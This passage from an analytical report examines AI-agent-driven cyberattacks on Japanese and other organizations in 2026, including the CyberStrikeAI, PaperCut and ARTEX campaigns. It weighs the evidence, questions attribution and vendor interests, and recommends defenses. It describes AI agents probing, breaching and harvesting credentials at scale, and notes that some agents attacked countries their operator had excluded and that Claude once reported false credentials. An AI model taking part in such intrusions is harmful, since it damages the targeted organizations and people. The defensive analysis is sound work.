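A larger overlap would be stronger evidence. In the separate ARTEX attacks, investigators identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches, as eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) also reported. No comparable overlap has appeared for CyberStrikeAI.

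### What an attacker's server can show

Chen and Matsukawa explain what their article covers and leaves out right after the introduction, before the three cases, and include a section near the end on what remains unknown. This order makes sense because all their findings depend on files and logs from servers that attackers had left exposed, and this material is much more informative on some points than on others.

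An operator's files are good evidence of what the operator was trying to do. A command history records what someone typed and in what order, and a target list identifies organizations the operator was interested in, including some that never noticed anything. Such files can also reveal planned crimes, which no victim could have reported yet. Trend Micro learned from session logs that the Russian-speaking botnet operator was also using AI to plan cryptocurrency phone scams against older people in the United States and Canada.

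The same kind of evidence is much weaker on theft. An operator who steals a database has good reason to move it somewhere safer and delete the first copy, so if Trend Micro found no stolen data on the CyberStrikeAI server, that would be only weak evidence that the operator took none. A file that looks like stolen data can also wrongly suggest a theft by the operator, because it may come from an older leak that someone else published.

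Part of the operation may also have run on other machines. The botnet operator needed only three text files, totaling about five kilobytes, to run the network, so moving it to a new server was easy. SecurityBrief US, summarizing research by Trend Micro, reports that attackers increasingly hide their command-and-control systems in trusted cloud services and other ordinary sites. Researchers who examine one exposed server may see the scanning but miss the system used to control any compromised machines.

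An attacker's records can be wrong as well. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude reported credentials that did not work, and CyberStrikeAI's agents could have made similar mistakes. Some companies also run decoy servers with deliberate flaws, and the attacker's log could record a successful check of a decoy in the same way as a check of a real system.

The target's own records could settle many of these questions. A web server's log may show the suspicious requests and how much data the server sent in reply, and a database log may show which records someone read. But some organizations keep logs for only a few weeks, and an attacker with enough access can delete them.

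Accounts of the attacks on the Mexican government differ widely. According to Sasaki, Bloomberg and others reported in February 2026 that attackers had obtained tax records and other information on more than 195 million people. The security company Gambit Security had investigated the attacks. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure may count records rather than people. Two of the named victims issued denials, but an organization may want to protect its reputation or may have missed the intrusion. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth without detailed records from the victims.

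Trend Micro could study these operators because they had left their servers open. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such a report and may use AI differently, which is another reason not to generalize from the three Japanese cases.

### Who was behind the attacks

According to TECH+, Trend Micro found Chinese-language features in all three cases. The Hacker News reports no evidence that the cases shared an operator. Neither outlet names a person, group or government as responsible.

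Chinese text on a server is weak evidence of who used it. More than a billion people in many countries speak Chinese. CyberStrikeAI comes from China, so some Chinese text may have come with the program. Attackers can also plant foreign words to mislead investigators. If a language model wrote some of the tools, the comments in their code may be in whatever language the model used.

Notes that an operator typed during an attack are better evidence of the operator's language than menus or comments in downloaded software. Even good evidence of language does not show where the operator lives or who, if anyone, is paying for the work.

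The use of CyberStrikeAI is weak evidence of who the October operator was, because anyone can download the tool. The attacker who had it during the FortiGate campaign spoke Russian, and the developer's apparent ties to the Chinese government are no better evidence about the October operator than about that attacker.

*スレットアトリビューション・フレームワーク*, TrendAI's description of how Trend Micro decides who is behind an attack, notes that many attackers use the same tools and share infrastructure. It warns that analysts can fall back on assumptions, select evidence that suits them or adopt a name that another company has already used. The method scores each piece of evidence by a common standard, maps the connections between attacks and includes a check for bias. It also lets analysts temporarily group related attacks before giving the attacker a final name.

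Trend Micro reported no evidence that the same operator was behind the three Japanese cases. Separate operators are the simpler explanation, because the cases differ in their tools, their targets and how much work the attackers gave to AI. One person could still have carried out all three using separate servers and different methods, and the exposed files might contain nothing that connects them.

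SecurityBrief US also reports Trend Micro's view that shared tools make attribution harder, although the broader aims of states often remain visible. Looking at likely aims does not help much here, because organizations in Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong could interest either a government seeking intelligence or a criminal seeking customer data to sell. Knowing the 19 organizations' industries might make one explanation more likely.

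### Trend Micro's commercial interest

Trend Micro sells protection against the attacks it describes. On October 12, 2026, TrendAI (2026) issued an urgent warning about the rise in security incidents in Japan. A week later, Trend Micro (2026) announced a support program worth up to 10 billion yen for Japanese organizations and individuals. The report on CyberStrikeAI followed four days after that.

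At least part of the program's value is in the company's own products. Mimura (2026), in *トレンドマイクロ、国内企業に最大100億円相当のセキュリティ支援*, explains that the company offers businesses license credits and expert help, smaller businesses a 60-day free trial, and individuals 90 days of free anti-scam software. Such offers can be useful to a company that has just discovered a weakness, but they are also a common way to find paying customers.

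On October 29, Trend Micro and two companies in the Sompo insurance group announced another arrangement, under which Sompo Japan's cyber insurance customers would receive attack surface management from December 1 (クラウド Watch, *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供*, 2026). Attack surface management looks for systems an organization has exposed to the internet and for weaknesses in them. Chen and Matsukawa had just written that attackers still enter through outdated exposed systems and faulty settings, which is a good reason to buy this service.

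The argument may still be correct, since Amazon had described a similar method of entry in the FortiGate campaign. Trend Micro's commercial interest is a better reason to question what it chose to emphasize, and when, than to doubt its figures. It could have frightened customers more by calling the 19 organizations victims, but it wrote of validation and classed two of its three cases below the AI-driven level.

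The other companies that investigated the autumn attacks have similar commercial interests. GMO, for example, sells penetration tests and other security services. The people interested in attack servers mostly work in security, so much of the public evidence about them comes from companies that sell security products or services.

### Repetition and confirmation

Nobody outside Trend Micro appears to have publicly confirmed the CyberStrikeAI findings. Trend Micro says it analyzed the three platforms itself.

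Several press articles give the same number of agents or the same three attacks because they repeat one investigation by Trend Micro. If Trend Micro had miscounted, they would repeat the mistake. The Hacker News covered the case on October 27. *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* (Jungco, 2026) and *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) followed on October 28, and TECH+ covered it on October 31.

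A second team could confirm the findings by examining a copy of the server's files. One of the 19 organizations could also help confirm them if its own logs contained requests from the attack server at the times in the attacker's records. A match would be strong evidence that the checks took place, because the organization's logs are independent of the attacker's records. Confirming a theft would take more evidence, such as a log of the data leaving or a stolen file with information that only the organization had.

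Some evidence from outside Trend Micro makes its account more plausible. Team Cymru had already found CyberStrikeAI on a server from the FortiGate campaign. The Straits Times reports that most of the roughly 1,000 suspected attack servers found by the Japan-led investigation hosted AI tools for finding weaknesses and stealing configuration files, which can contain passwords. But neither investigation tested Trend Micro's count of 19 organizations or its figure of 44 agents.

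## Whether this way of attacking changes what defenders must do

Trend Micro argues that attackers still get in through outdated systems exposed to the internet and through faulty settings, but that AI lets them try far more systems than before. If both claims are true, familiar defenses still work, but an organization with a neglected system can no longer count on attackers overlooking it.

### The same ways in

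Trend Micro's other two cases support the claim about old weaknesses better than the CyberStrikeAI case does. In those two, the attackers used default or stored passwords and published vulnerabilities. Accounts of the CyberStrikeAI case, in which AI did the most work, do not specify which weaknesses the platform checked for.

Most of the Japanese specialists the technology site @IT interviewed from October 6 to 9 also saw old weaknesses behind that autumn's data leaks. Tabuchi (2026), in *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”*, presents six of their answers. Hiroshi Kawaguchi said the flaws and faulty settings had been there for months or years. Sen Ueno warned that blaming AI for the damage in Japan distracts from the real causes.

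Motoki Nishio pointed to stolen passwords, saying that login credentials for almost all the affected companies had gone on sale shortly before the attacks. Using stolen passwords is also an old method, but installing updates does not stop an attacker who has a valid password.

Takayuki Sugiura emphasized AI more, saying AI agents had become better than ordinary security engineers at breaking in. If that is right, an agent could find weaknesses that a company's own staff had looked for and missed.

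Caruana (2026), in *Stop saying AI hacked the system*, takes the opposite view and compares AI to a burglar who climbs in through an unlocked side window. But the comparison doesn't fit Caruana's examples well, including one in which an AI agent got into a gym's systems to move someone up the queue for a class. Caruana writes that the AI found a previously undiscovered vulnerability in each case, and a system's owner cannot install an update for a flaw that nobody has reported. Trend Micro's claim fairly describes the attacks that investigators have documented in Japan, but it may not hold for later ones.

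### Far more attempts

Scanning programs could check thousands of systems long before AI agents existed, but attackers had too few people to follow up on the results. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, gives the example of two criminals who hired a programmer in 2016 to write a script that tested leaked passwords. The script found more than 100,000 working sets of credentials. The criminals used one to break into Uber and had time to use only one other before their arrest.

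Agents can do much of that follow-up work. Sanabria summarizes research by the consulting firm NorForge on criminals who used Cairn, an open-source AI tool that works toward whatever goal its user sets. They knew so little about security that they left their own servers open, yet the tool found credit card details and cryptocurrency for them. About 90% of its attempts failed, but an attempt cost only $4.17, so each successful break-in cost about $50.

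At that price, a high failure rate matters much less. Caruana argues that attackers can now make money from victims who yield only a few hundred dollars each, which would make small businesses worth attacking. NorForge's figures make this plausible, though turning stolen data into money also has costs.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 systems are exposed to the internet and an attacker randomly picks which ones to check. Checking 100 a week would give the attacker a 1% chance of reaching a particular neglected system that week, and checking 5,000 would give a 50% chance.

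Now suppose that each attacker works through the whole list without repeats, which takes the slower one 100 weeks and the faster one two. If a company takes four weeks to repair a flaw, the slower attacker has a 4% chance of attacking before the repair, while the faster one is certain to. If the company repairs the flaw in a day, the faster attacker's chance falls to about 7%.

An attacker can check a well-protected server every week without getting in. The extra attempts mainly hurt organizations that have left a way in that no attacker has used yet.

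CyberStrikeAI is weak evidence of scale. Its checks covered at least 19 identifiable organizations, which a small team could have checked by hand, though probably not as quickly. The clearest evidence comes from a different campaign.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that organizations use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to exploit the same flaws.

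GreyNoise runs a worldwide network of sensors that attract and record attacks. Its *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) found that the attacker then used AI agents to compromise at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Two of the servers were in Japan.

According to *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026), the attacker started with an empty workspace and broke into a real victim's server in under four hours. At one point, the agents compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

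Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* also dates the start of the campaign to August 31, based on files the company recovered. The PaperCut findings therefore have support from two investigations, unlike those on CyberStrikeAI.

Few of the break-ins gave the attacker control of a whole network. According to GreyNoise, the agents collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive system secrets from 147. They gained full administrator control in only 12 cases, about 3%.

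Almost half of the compromised servers, 204, belonged to schools and other educational organizations. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut's software rather than a decision to attack education. A school could be compromised simply because it ran the software on a server the agents could reach.

News reports emphasized that the agents attacked countries their operator had told them to avoid. Of the 440 servers in GreyNoise's table, 20, or about 5%, were in eight of the 28 countries on the operator's list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. Markovic also names Russia among the countries with victims, but the table contains no Russian servers.

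So the agents did not ignore the list altogether. It may have kept them away from many other systems, or PaperCut may have few customers in those countries. GreyNoise does not know why the agents departed from the list. An organization would be unwise to rely on its attacker's instructions for protection.

### Whether routine patching is fast enough

The PaperCut campaign threatened even schools that updated their systems regularly. A school that had installed every available update by August 26 still had both flaws. It then had four days to install the patches before this attacker started.

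Many organizations install updates on a fixed schedule, often monthly. If a patch is equally likely to come out on any day of a 30-day cycle, only about 13% of organizations on that schedule will install it within four days. With a weekly cycle, about 57% will. Even organizations that kept to their schedules would have left many servers vulnerable when the agents reached them.

Defenders can answer much of this objection by acting faster on exposed systems than on the rest. Monthly patching may still be reasonable for a computer that nobody can reach from the internet. If attackers are already using a flaw in an exposed server, the organization has to install the patch within days or disconnect the server until it can. An organization that had done so by August 30 would have closed both flaws before this campaign began.

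Patching would not have helped against whoever was exploiting the flaws before the patches existed. Markovic reports that PaperCut also urged customers to restrict access to the server from the public internet. Unlike a patch, this can protect against undiscovered flaws, as long as the attacker has no other way into the network. GreyNoise found that a web firewall, which filters suspicious requests, had stopped one attack.

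Speed is also a problem after a break-in. When the agents gained full administrator control, they took between five and 144 minutes. An employee who reads security alerts each morning would probably see the warning too late, so some of the response has to be automatic.

This gives some support to Trend Micro's *Redefining Enterprise Defense in the Era of AI-Led Cyberattacks*, which in November 2025 urged companies to adopt security platforms driven by AI agents. That advice is slightly at odds with the company's later emphasis on open security weaknesses, but the two can be reconciled because closing a weakness prevents a break-in and fast detection limits the damage from one. A fast response doesn't always need AI, though, since a fixed rule that disconnects a print server when it starts collecting passwords could work just as quickly.

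### How many attackers have these tools

The danger to a neglected system also depends on how many attackers are looking for it. In the illustration above, 50 slow attackers choosing targets independently would together have about a 40% chance of reaching a given system in a week, not far below the fast attacker's 50%.

JPCERT/CC put the number of suspected attack servers at about 1,000, the largest count from Japan. According to The Straits Times, the servers may have targeted websites worldwide. One contained traces of a programming tool made by Anthropic. Some publicly accessible servers held software for studying the internal structure of smartphone apps.

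An independent count was even larger. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI attack tools on November 23, including around 500 of CyberStrikeAI. The foundation scans the internet daily for 15 such programs.

JPCERT/CC counted servers it suspected of being bases for attacks, while the foundation counted every copy it could see from the internet, including some that belong to security teams testing systems with permission. Neither total shows how many attackers there are, because one person can run many servers.

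CyberStrikeAI has almost certainly spread since the start of the year. Team Cymru found 21 addresses running it over several weeks in January and February, while the foundation found about 500 on most days in the week to November 23. The two groups used different methods, so the exact growth is uncertain, but the methods alone probably don't explain a difference of more than 20 times.

Less is known about what these copies were doing. From November 9 to 23, the foundation's decoy systems received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack tools. That is about 2% of the number of copies it counted on November 23. The others may have been idle, used for legitimate tests, or attacking systems the foundation does not monitor.

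Withdrawing a tool after its release seems to do little to stop it spreading. Murata (2026), in *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは 中国政府と連携する攻撃者も使用、各国で悪用確認*, reports that the developer of ARTEX stopped publishing it but that modified versions were multiplying. In the week to November 23, the foundation saw the number of exposed copies of one modified version rise from a handful to around 200.

The number of data leaks that companies announce is a poorer guide to the scale of attacks. Toshio Nawa told @IT that the rise in reports since September is not proof of a sudden rise in attacks. Some reports concern older break-ins that came to light only after an investigation. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead several companies to announce leaks.

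The attacks on South Korean banks may show how much one person can do with AI, but one person's responsibility for them is still only alleged. The Washington Post reported around November 1 that attacks on at least nine banks had allegedly been traced to one man. CrowdStrike found only that someone used ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions. GMO dates the start of that campaign to late September.

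Finding the software on an attack server cannot show how many people were involved. If the allegation is correct, the case would be strong evidence that AI lets one attacker do work that once needed a team. Until there is evidence about the man's role, the PaperCut campaign is a safer example, although GreyNoise does not show that the campaign's operator worked alone either.

### Defensive measures at each stage

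An organization can interrupt an attack as early as reconnaissance by having fewer systems for the attacker to find. Trend Micro's emphasis on old exposed systems implies that an organization should first list everything it has on the internet. Nawa gave a similar warning about information left behind in environments that companies no longer use. Companies can switch off abandoned websites so that attackers can't target them, and delete the customer records stored there so that there is less to steal.

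A specialist whom @IT did not name said companies can take basic measures without spending money. That is true of switching off an old server or changing a setting, but finding the server takes staff time, which a small company may not have.

Updates and correct settings work against vulnerability discovery and validation. The attacker may still find the server, but a check for a known flaw will find nothing.

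Strong passwords and a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, can stop an attacker who tries to get in with a default or stolen password. They also make it harder for the attacker to return later with the same password. Companies whose credentials are already on sale also need to replace them, because the second check may not cover every system.

JPCERT/CC's findings suggest that the suspected servers were used to look for configuration files. Organizations should therefore keep these files out of public reach and change any passwords in files that outsiders may have read. These steps can keep a small mistake from leading to a wider compromise.

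The center also believes that attackers analyzed smartphone apps and then tried to get in through the interfaces that connect apps to other systems. A company that tests only its public website could miss a weakness in those interfaces. The server behind an app has to check whether each request is allowed, because an attacker can send requests without using the app.

Blocking connections to known attack servers can interrupt command and control and may stop some reconnaissance. The Shadowserver Foundation gives network owners free daily reports that identify addresses running AI attack tools. Such lists go out of date quickly because attackers can move to new servers within minutes. Blocking a trusted cloud service could also disrupt ordinary business.

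To protect against exfiltration, Caruana recommends encrypting data wherever possible. An attacker who copies an encrypted file without the key should be unable to read it. Encryption helps much less when the attacker takes over an account or website that can already read the data, and many web systems must be able to read it to serve their customers. Limiting how many records one account can retrieve would help in that case.

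Defenders can take all of these measures without knowing whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. An organization that cannot do everything at once should start with internet-facing systems that hold valuable data or give access to it, since agents can find those systems even if nobody chose the organization as a target.

### Official responses in Japan

By early December, Japan's official response included warnings, investigation and plans for more help. After the National Cybersecurity Office issued a warning in October, JPCERT/CC analyst Ken Sajo predicted that attacks would become more sophisticated, since the use of AI in cyberattacks was still at an early stage.

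JPCERT/CC's tracking of attack servers can help investigators warn targets before a theft. It is less useful against operators who replace their servers often, and it does not fix the weaknesses in the targets' own systems.

The Straits Times also reported that Japan would set up a "cyber rescue team" after the wave of attacks. If the team helps victims recover, as its name suggests, it could be most useful to smaller organizations without security staff to investigate a break-in or restore their systems. But the PaperCut agents sometimes took full control of a network within minutes, and a team called in after a break-in would usually arrive too late to prevent that.
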